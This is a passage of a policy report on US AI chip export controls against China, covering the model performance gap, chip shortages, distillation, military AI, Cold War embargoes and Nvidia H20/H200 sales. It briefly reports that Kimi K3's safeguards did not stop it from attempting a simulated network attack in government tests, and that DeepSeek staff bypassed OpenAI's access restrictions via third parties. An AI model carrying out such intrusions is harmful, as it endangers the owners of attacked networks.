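DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and the puzzles and program-rewriting tasks were not public, so developers could not easily prepare for them. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

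The same problem affects the percentages in news reports. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These figures compare scores rather than dates. If two models both answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, their scores will be less than 10 points apart, even if one is much better at harder work.

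Measuring the gap in months is also difficult, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in December. The lag is 11 months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and five months if measured from the July model, which still outscores it. A straight line between the two American models reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 prefers fitted lines like this one because the other two methods over- or underestimate the gap.

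The choice of method can change an estimate of the lag by months. In 2026, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were on average eight index points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI translated into a lag of four months. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. A three-month difference between two lag estimates may therefore mean very little.

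In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to have nearly closed the gap with American models. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, while the best American models averaged 20 successes, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

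By November, estimates of the overall gap had not fallen. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. All these comparisons depend on released models, so the real lag is longer if American companies keep their strongest models private for longer than Chinese companies do.

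### What do Chinese developers say?

Several Chinese developers reported delays in November 2026. Tencent said its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly and not return to its previous pace until 2028. Z.AI (Zhipu) reportedly postponed its next model because of the latest American restrictions.

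Companies rarely benefit from telling investors they are falling behind, so these statements are fairly good evidence of a shortage. But a company that is late for other reasons may blame US export controls. The November rule on foreign data centres was eight days old when EconoTimes published its article, and operators still had time to get licences, so the delays probably reflect older shortages or an expectation that renting would soon become harder.

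There had been signs of shortages for months. After Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers and it capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous level, according to Asia Society, a New York non-profit. Observatorio Global's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that Moonshot later suspended new subscriptions because it lacked computing power. Chinese chips have not filled the gap. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo said of Chinese developers in an Egypt Independent article.

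Alibaba nevertheless says it will train its next model on Chinese-made chips, and DeepSeek has already used Huawei's chips for some of its training. Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted by EconoTimes, thinks domestic chips can handle some of the work of running models, but that training a frontier model requires the most advanced processors. If Alibaba releases its next model on time and it keeps up with American models, the case for controls on Nvidia's chips will weaken.

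### Why isn't the lag longer?

From computing power alone, one would expect the lag to be longer. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold every year. A developer with 1/*r* of the leader's computing power would then reach the same size of run after:

Lag in years = log(*r*) / log(4)

The most relevant ratio is between individual companies, since a developer can't train a model on its rivals' chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. By the formula, a developer with a fifth of its rival's computing power would lag by 14 months, and one with a tenth would lag by 20. The fourfold growth is an assumption, and developers don't all spend the same share of their chips on training. But the measured lag is only about half of the 14 months, so Chinese developers are probably making up for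 much of the shortage in other ways.

One way to cope with limited access to chips is to use them more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and memory management have made hardware controls much less effective. DeepSeek's low costs give this argument some support. In CAISI's tests, its V4 model was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

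However, more efficient methods do not remove the advantage of having more chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company with seven times as many chips can use it too and still train seven times as much. The method closes the gap only while competitors can't copy it, and they can study the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. DeepSeek, Chatham House's main example, also trained largely on Nvidia chips, so its success is poor evidence that restricting those chips makes no difference.

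Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, and sometimes on the reasoning behind them. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. According to Just Security, OpenAI disclosed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had sent requests through third parties to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the practice as one way China works around its "large and growing" shortage of computing power.

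Distillation could explain why the lag has been both short and persistent. A developer can't copy a model before it exists, but can catch up quickly afterwards. Distillation can't explain everything, since Chinese companies still need a good model of their own to train and chips to train it on. Nobody has measured how many months it takes off the lag.

Chinese companies also still have the chips they bought legally. In 2024, they received roughly one million Nvidia chips, mostly the weakened H800 and H20, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A researcher cited by EconoTimes says that roughly a third of the computing power inside China comes from Chinese-made chips, a third from chips that arrived under licence or before the controls, and a third from smuggled chips. According to the same report, smuggling seemed to peak between late 2024 and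 mid-2025. Prices for restricted chips in China have since risen, which suggests that supply has tightened, though smugglers may also have become better at hiding their shipments.

Stockpiled and smuggled chips probably helped China limit its lag, because it could have done little with efficient methods or copied answers without good chips. Export controls can also affect stockpiling and smuggling more directly than the other factors. A stockpile becomes less useful each year as American companies install newer chips, so the effect of the controls could grow even if enforcement stayed the same.

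### Why can a good model still be scarce?

A developer trains a model once, but serving it takes more computing power with each additional user. Suppose training a leading model takes 50,000 AI chips for three months. A country with 2 million chips and one with 14 million can both easily spare that many. But if each country uses half its chips to serve users, and one chip can serve 100 people at once, the first can serve 100 million people at a time and the second 700 million.

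The difference matters more for AI agents, which may work on a task for hours. If each agent occupies a tenth of a chip, the same two countries could run 10 million and 70 million agents. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. Among the largest sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

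China as a whole may still have had enough chips for the AI that people were using. ChinaTalk estimated that serving all the country's users would take about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, or 8% of the country's estimated total. But demand has peaks, and the chips belong to many owners, so Moonshot can run out even if Alibaba or a local government has chips to spare. The figure would also rise quickly if people switched from chatting with models to using agents.

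Foreign data centres relieve some of the pressure from China's chip shortage. Because many Chinese models are open-weight, an American or Malaysian company can download one and run it on its own Nvidia chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Asia Society puts Chinese models at nearly 30% of worldwide use of open models. The shortage therefore does little to limit how many foreigners can use Chinese models, but it does limit the services that Chinese companies sell from their own servers, and so the revenue that could pay for the next model.

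### Has the shortage affected the Chinese military?

There is much less evidence about military AI than about commercial AI. C4ADS found from procurement records that institutes with defence ties have bought small numbers of restricted chips, but the records don't show how the institutes used them.

Research papers reveal somewhat more about the military's interests. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed more than 60 papers in which Chinese military researchers used the outputs of American models. According to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, the researchers used distillation to make smaller models that have selected abilities and can run on modest hardware. If the military can do what it wants with such models, denying it advanced chips will have little effect. SiliconANGLE (2026) also describes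 the work as a way around the controls. But the papers show only that researchers tried this, and many military research projects never become working equipment.

In a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), CNAS judged that China's leading large models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that the military had not deployed them widely because they use too much energy and respond too slowly. More efficient chips would presumably help with both problems, so the controls may be delaying deployment, but this is an inference.

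The tests of Kimi K3 give a better idea of what the military could do with a commercial model. British and American testers had it attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. A military unit could run the downloaded model on its own servers. With a few servers it could make a few attempts at a time, but attacking thousands of networks at once would require far more chips.

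The controls are therefore more likely to have limited the scale of Chinese military AI than to have denied the military any particular ability. Even the limit on scale is uncertain, because the military could get chips ahead of civilian users when they are scarce. None of the papers, purchases or model tests shows that a chip shortage delayed a specific military project.

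## What did earlier technology embargoes achieve?

Earlier technology embargoes leaked too, but most still brought some benefit to the countries that imposed them. Western controls on the Soviet bloc probably delayed Soviet military technology by a few years. American controls on supercomputers worked well until ordinary computers became nearly as powerful. Russia still finds Western parts for its weapons, but since 2022 it has paid much more for many restricted goods and received fewer of them. AI chips resemble all three cases in some ways, and the closest comparison depends largely on how many chips the buyer wants.

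### Denying weapons or denying growth

In 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and nearly all of NATO. Officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods that members would not sell to the bloc, such as computers, telecoms equipment and metalworking machines. A related committee did the same for China. CoCom was never based on a treaty, and its members disbanded it in 1994.

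Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, distinguishes two export-control policies. A strategic embargo withholds goods that would directly improve the target's weapons and leaves other trade alone. Economic warfare withholds goods that would help the target's economy grow, on the theory that a richer country can afford a stronger army. Both policies would deny machines to a submarine shipyard, but only economic warfare would deny drilling equipment to an ordinary oil company.

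Many goods fall between these two examples. Western companies supplied equipment for a Soviet truck factory on the Kama River, and governments treated the factory as civilian. The units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 used its trucks, which infuriated American politicians. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, write that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow strategic embargo. American officials pushed for something closer to economic warfare when they felt most threatened, as during the Korean War and after the invasion of Afghanistan. Their allies generally preferred to keep trading.

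The AI chip controls are officially a strategic embargo. But the chips an army uses to analyse satellite images can also run a shopping website's chatbot, so withholding them has some of the effects of economic warfare, whatever the government intends.

### What the Soviet Union obtained anyway

In 1987, American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had more advanced propellers than the Soviet Union had ever made before. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had broken CoCom's rules by selling computer-controlled milling machines to Soviet buyers. A shipyard in Leningrad used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track.

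Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment, also against the rules. The French government defended those sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well". Each unpunished violation therefore made the next one easier to justify, which is a good reason to enforce a control even when one more sale would do little harm.

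The Soviet government also ran a large operation to steal technology. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents worked on it worldwide, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. But the CIA also complained that the Soviets learned a lot from scientific journals, conferences and legal trade, and stricter policing of CoCom's lists would not have stopped that.

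It is hard to tell how much difference the leaks made. The US Defense Department, using evidence from a defector who had worked in the KGB's technology directorate, calculated that they had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. But in 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the department's export control work, credited the controls with contributing to an electronics lead of only two to five years. Officials evidently had no reliable way to measure the gap. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

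### Did copying Western computers backfire?

Soviet engineers copied many of the Western chips and computers they obtained. The historian Chris Miller argues that this policy of copying kept the country behind, because by the time a Soviet factory could make the copy, Western companies had moved on to newer designs.

Suppose copying a computer takes five years, and the best computers double in speed every two years. The copy will then be slower than the newest Western machine by a factor of:

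2^(5/2) ≈ 5.7

However, this copier's lag stays at five years. Showing that copying made the Soviet position worse would require knowing how well Soviet engineers would have done with their own designs.

The Soviet Union also designed powerful computers itself, which provides some evidence on this. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, reports that the most powerful Soviet machine to go into series production was the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s. It performed 94 million calculations per second. The American Cray-1, released in 1976, had a theoretical peak of 160 million. Soviet designers who worked independently were therefore also about ten years behind, and a weak chip industry held them back whether they copied or not.

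Lind and Mastanduno put most of the blame on central planning. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas. Trying new technology could make them miss a quota, and they gained little if it worked. Hanson found that imported chemical plants left Soviet industry dependent on foreign help. In one case, British exporters had to expand an instruction to open a valve, telling operators to use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise.

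Copying probably kept the Soviet Union a follower. But if the Defense Department's figures are even roughly right, stolen technology also helped it catch up in microelectronics, so the claim that copying left it further behind is doubtful.

China uses foreign technology much better than the Soviet Union did. Its companies compete for customers at home and abroad, and now lead the world in products such as solar panels and batteries. Lind and Mastanduno infer that leaks will help China more than they helped the Soviet Union, and that the controls might even speed up Chinese innovation. The first inference is convincing, but the second is less convincing for advanced chips, since SMIC and CXMT still struggle to make them reliably despite eager customers and generous state support.

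### Why the lists grow and the partners quarrel

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that lists of controlled goods grow, the target gets many of the goods anyway, and the countries imposing the controls quarrel with each other.

CoCom's lists grew partly because officials changed their minds about what made technology dangerous. In 1976, an American report argued that they should worry less about products, such as computers, and more about the knowledge needed to make them. The Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas. Since civilian and military factories use the same knowledge, the new approach covered far more trade. Officials also had a political reason to keep even harmless products on the list, which carried little risk, because they could expect trouble from Congress if a product they had freed later turned up in a Soviet weapon. In the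 1980s, the department was still insisting on controls for personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

Longer embargo lists led to more requests for exceptions, which reached thousands a year in the 1970s. Under one exception, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies, including those working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts. The United States now claims similar authority over foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. Such claims give foreign companies a reason to avoid American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite the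 satellite industry, where restrictions of this kind helped reduce the American share of the world market from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

America's partners have more to lose today. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. But the United States needs only a few countries to cooperate to control the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it has more leverage over their companies than it had over European pipeline builders.

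The claim that control lists grow is only partly true of the AI chip controls. They expanded in 2023 and 2024, but the Trump administration has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals, and of its H200. CoCom also loosened its controls in the 1970s, when relations were calmer. In both cases, the lists seem to have changed with the political climate at least as much as with military need.

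### When is a computer too common to control?

Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. This became impossible once manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the government lifted controls on the first models. It kept controls on supercomputers, which a few American and Japanese companies made in small numbers. Goodman and colleagues describe the Cold War controls on these machines as "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained one and used it.

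By the 1990s, the difficulty was deciding which computers counted as supercomputers. The official threshold rose from 195 Mtops in 1991 to 1,500 in 1994. Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was a forerunner of TPP. The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to find a better way to set the threshold.

They reasoned that controls make sense only if some dangerous projects need powerful computers, if hostile countries are able to carry out such projects, and if governments can control the computers. A sensible threshold must therefore satisfy:

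max(*U*, *F*) < threshold < *M*

*U* is the power of the best computer that governments can't realistically control, and *F* is the power of the best one that the target can make or get from outside the regime. *M* is the least power needed for the dangerous projects that controls can still prevent. A control threshold below *U* or *F* burdens sellers without stopping the target, while one above *M* lets the target buy computers powerful enough for those projects.

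To estimate *U*, the researchers considered how large a computer was, how many the manufacturer sold, how easily the owner could upgrade it and whether dealers resold it. A workstation that dealers sold by the thousand would become uncontrollable within about two years of its release. To estimate *M*, they asked people who ran American military projects what the smallest computer was that could do the job. Designing the F-22 fighter, for instance, took much less computing power than the best machines of the time offered.

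They put *U* at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. Many of the military projects needed about 7,000 Mtops, and another group needed about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would have passed the test, but the study predicted that the opening would soon close:

| Date | Best uncontrollable computer (Mtops) | Could controls stop projects needing 7,000? | Could they stop projects needing 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
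| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | No | Yes |
| Before 2000 | More than 16,000 | No | No |

New projects that needed still more power could reopen the gap. But *M* tends to fall for any given project, because programmers find ways to do the same job with fewer calculations. The paper therefore called on the government to repeat the exercise at least once a year.

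### What happened to the 1990s thresholds

In January 1996, the Clinton administration set different thresholds for civilian and military buyers in countries such as Russia and China. Civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, while military buyers needed one from 2,000 Mtops upwards. The military threshold was well below the level the study treated as controllable. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials couldn't tell congressional auditors how they had chosen it.

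The auditors also found that the study had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and that it had examined American military projects instead of what Russia or China could do. Their own inquiries suggested that such countries could not easily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This was a serious objection, because governments can call a technology "uncontrollable" as an excuse for not trying to control it. In 2000, GAO complained in a second report, *Export Controls*, that the government still had not clearly defined the word.

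Separating civilian from military buyers proved difficult too. Exporters had to decide which kind of customer they had, often without information that only the government possessed. Seventeen computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. American officials were supposed to check on computers after delivery, but China would not always let them in. Even when they could visit, they confirmed only where a computer was, not how it was used.

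Some dangerous projects needed very little computing power. A US Energy Department study summarised by GAO found that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. More powerful machines would help China most, especially under a nuclear test ban. For the simple bomb, *M* was already below *U*, so no computer threshold could have helped.

The general prediction that ordinary computers would overtake the thresholds was right. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) found that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops by 2004. Many home computers would therefore have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996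 rules.

The restrictions also encouraged at least one country, India, to build its own supercomputers. Indian scientists disliked the price of foreign models and the conditions attached to them, and in 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, which combined dozens of commercially available processors. India did this without an advanced chip industry, and later sold Param machines to Canada, France, Germany and others. Huawei similarly links many weaker chips, although it can't freely buy the chips it needs.

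### Do AI chips pass the test?

The AI controls fail when judged one chip at a time. Smugglers can evidently deliver the H100, whose TPP is more than three times the official threshold, so *U* is above the threshold.

But a single chip is probably the wrong thing to measure. A weapons designer in 1995 needed one powerful computer, whereas a company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place and enough electricity to run them. Data centres of that size, like old supercomputers, are few, immovable and hard to hide. The November 2026 rule, which measures the computing power that a foreign data centre rents to Chinese companies, therefore has a better chance of passing the test than a limit on individual chips.

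This reasoning is much less helpful inside China, where American inspectors can't go and Huawei's production raises *F* every year. It also helps little with small military projects, because nobody has publicly established how much computing power they need.

Today's controls have an advantage over those of the 1990s because leading AI chips still come from a handful of designers and factories. In the 1990s, companies in many countries made personal computers, which became as powerful as the supercomputers of a few years earlier. If home computers one day match an H100, today's threshold will be as obsolete as the one from 1996, but AI developers will by then be using far more powerful machines.

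### How a leaking embargo works as a tax

Goodman and colleagues observed that controls can be useful even when they fail to stop a purchase, because they force the buyer to spend more money, time and effort. Russia is the best recent evidence of this. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others restricted exports to Russia of chips, machine tools and other goods useful for making weapons. China did not join them and has become Russia's main supplier.

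Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, a study for the Bank of Finland, compared the prices of restricted and unrestricted goods before and after the invasion. Chinese prices for restricted goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. They rose by only 9% for similar goods that China sold to other countries, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). (Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, instead describes the 9% as the rise in other countries' prices to Russia.)

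Ball bearings, which tanks and factories both need, show the effect clearly. Ma reports that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%. The average price therefore changed by a factor of:

1.76 / 0.87 ≈ 2.02

Russia spent three-quarters more on Chinese bearings but received fewer of them, because the price had roughly doubled.

For the buyer, this works like a tax. If the price of a restricted part rises by a share *t*, a fixed budget buys only 1/(1 + *t*) as many parts. A rise of 87% reduces the number by almost half. But the extra money goes to Chinese manufacturers and middlemen rather than to a government, which gives them a strong interest in continuing the trade.

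### How heavy is the tax on Russia?

Estimates of how much more Russia pays for restricted goods vary widely. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, reports that Chinese prices for these goods have risen by 40% to 60% more than prices for other goods, and that prices for restricted goods from Central Asia have doubled. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, calculated that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300% more for a group of war-critical goods than China's other customers did. But when they compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with the world price, the difference was below 50% for most of the war. They warn that the results depend heavily on the method.

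A higher average price can also mean that Russia is buying better goods. If a Russian factory used to buy cheap bearings from China and precise ones from Germany, and now buys both from China, the average Chinese price will rise even if no seller charges more. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia was already paying China more than other customers did in 2021. Differences in quality might explain that gap, so the rise since the invasion is better evidence of the controls' effect than the size of the gap. Prices can also understate the harm the controls do, since Russian companies report in surveys that the replacements are often of lower quality.

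The effect on quantities is easier to see, though studies disagree on its size. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records and found that total imports of restricted products fell by 27% through 2023, even after counting goods that came through other countries. Output fell by 14% at Russian firms that had relied on those imports, and companies in the military supply chain had similar losses. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the sanctioning coalition had fully made up for the lost trade in two-thirds of strategic products.

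None of this stopped the war. Russia has increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools, despite paying China roughly four times what other customers pay. Ukrainian investigators keep finding restricted Western parts in Russian weapons. A missile needs few chips, and they are a small part of its cost. If a $1 million missile contains $1,000 of restricted parts, quadrupling their price makes the missile only 0.3% more expensive.

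Higher chip prices burden a commercial AI developer far more than a missile factory, because chips make up much of the cost of a large AI data centre. At twice the normal price, which some Chinese buyers have paid for smuggled chips, 10,000 H100s would cost about $375 million more.

China also has fewer alternative suppliers than Russia. Russia can buy replacements from China, the world's largest manufacturer, which makes many of the restricted goods itself. No country outside the American-led controls makes AI chips as good as Nvidia's, so smugglers supplying China have to divert chips that Nvidia sold to someone else. But higher prices for Nvidia's chips also lead Chinese customers to buy from Huawei. Russia's chip industry is too weak to benefit much from higher prices, so most of the extra money Russia pays goes abroad.

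## Does selling China weaker chips legally reduce smuggling and self-reliance?

Selling China weaker chips legally has so far done little to reduce smuggling or China's drive to make its own. The United States has tried it with two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. After Washington reopened sales of each chip, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, so neither reopening was a full test. But smugglers were active in 2024, when Chinese companies could buy the H20 without a licence, so a legal supply of weaker chips evidently doesn't end the demand for better ones.

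### The case for legal sales

If a Chinese company can buy a fairly good Nvidia chip legally, with a warranty and technical support, it has less reason to buy from a smuggler or Huawei. Supporters of licensed access (sales that the controlling government approves) hope this will shrink the black market and leave Huawei with less money to improve its chips.

They also want to keep Chinese developers on American software. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to run code on its chips, and a company with years of CUDA code must adapt and test it before moving to Huawei's newer system, CANN. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Jensen Huang made a similar case in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market (Technopolis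 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also argues that chip companies need large markets to pay for research and factories, so sales in China help American firms stay ahead and make it harder for Chinese firms to grow. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* concedes that China won't depend on American chips forever, but argues for delaying China's progress for as long as possible.

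The argument about research money is weak at present, because Nvidia gets little of its revenue from China. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2%. The argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere collapsed.

Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to allow chip sales but keep its controls on chipmaking machines. That combination would put the most pressure on Huawei, which would benefit Nvidia.

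### Should the permitted level rise?

A government that allows sales of weaker chips has to decide whether the limit should rise as technology improves. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had used a "sliding scale" to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. He said it should now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

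Rhodium Group calls the policy that followed "freeze-in-place". The government fixes the permitted level of performance, so the gap widens as American chips improve. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises and China stays a set distance behind. Suppose the best American chip has a performance of 100 and doubles every two years, and China may buy chips of up to 50 at the start:

| Year | Best American chip | Limit if frozen | American lead | Limit on a sliding scale | American lead |
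|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 times | 50 | 2 times |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 4 times | 100 | 2 times |
| 4 | 400 | 50 | 8 times | 200 | 2 times |
| 6 | 800 | 50 | 16 times | 400 | 2 times |

The frozen limit widens the lead only while China can't make better chips itself. If Huawei reached 100 in year 4, the lead would be fourfold instead of eightfold. Nvidia still couldn't sell China anything above 50, so Huawei would have the Chinese market for better chips to itself. Trump administration officials used this argument to defend the H20 sales.

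The argument's weakness is that Huawei may have a good chip but be unable to make many. A government using a sliding scale therefore needs to know how many chips Huawei can produce. In July 2025, Rhodium Group reported that US government sources put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 Ascend chips. Other estimates, which included chips with TSMC dies that Huawei had obtained through intermediaries, reached 700,000 or more. An official using the higher figure would have had a much stronger reason to raise the limit.

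ITIF's proposal avoids this problem by having American companies wait six or 12 months after releasing a chip before accepting Chinese orders for it. Nvidia would no longer design special models for China. The proposal would be far more permissive than current policy. By July 2025, Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips that year, according to Rhodium Group, so even a 12-month wait would have opened Blackwell sales to China by 2026.

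The change from the H20 to the H200 didn't follow either model. The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. The H200 matches the H100 and has a little under half the power of a Blackwell chip. By allowing it, Washington narrowed the gap between China and the frontier instead of holding it steady. But the new limit is fixed, and Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, so the gap will widen again unless officials raise the limit.

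### What happened when Washington banned the H20?

On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. In July, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the ban. Supporters of legal sales can cite this as evidence that the ban led customers to buy from smugglers.

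The report doesn't establish that smuggling surged after the ban. The smuggled chip in most demand was the Blackwell B200, which China could never buy legally, and smugglers may have sold more of them because Nvidia was making more. The $1 billion also needs to be compared with sales in the months before the ban. At about the Supermicro price of $17,700 per H100-equivalent, it would have bought 56,000 H100-equivalents, and at twice that price, 28,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole of 2025 implies an average of 120,000 per quarter. The newspaper's figure was a minimum, however, so the real total could have been much higher.

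Smuggling before the ban is more informative. China received roughly one million Nvidia chips legally in 2024, mostly weakened models, and Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in another 169,000. Legal sales at that scale clearly didn't stop smuggling, though there might have been more of it without them.

Washington reversed the ban on H20 sales to China in July 2025 and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. But Chinese demand didn't recover. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025. China had imported almost $18 billion of these chips before the ban.

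American officials had also made the H20 a riskier purchase. Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted the ban in exchange for Chinese rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. After the reversal, officials also claimed that they had always intended to use the ban as leverage in negotiations. A Chinese company could reasonably conclude that its supply of chips depended on the next trade dispute.

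### How the H200 sales worked

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and that the US government would receive 25% of the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from TSMC in Taiwan to China. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October 2026, it would have raised $600 million, about five times the annual budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

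BIS's January 2026 rule also limits how much of a chip a company can ship to China to half of what it ships to US customers, measured in total computing power. If American buyers took 400,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could get at most 200,000. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the seller must certify that the sales won't cause shortages in the United States.

By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s. Approved companies could buy up to 100,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If all ten had the same allowance, they could have bought a million chips in total. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a million H200s would have increased that by half. That is more than Epoch's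 median estimate for all the smuggling up to then.

### How many H200s reached China?

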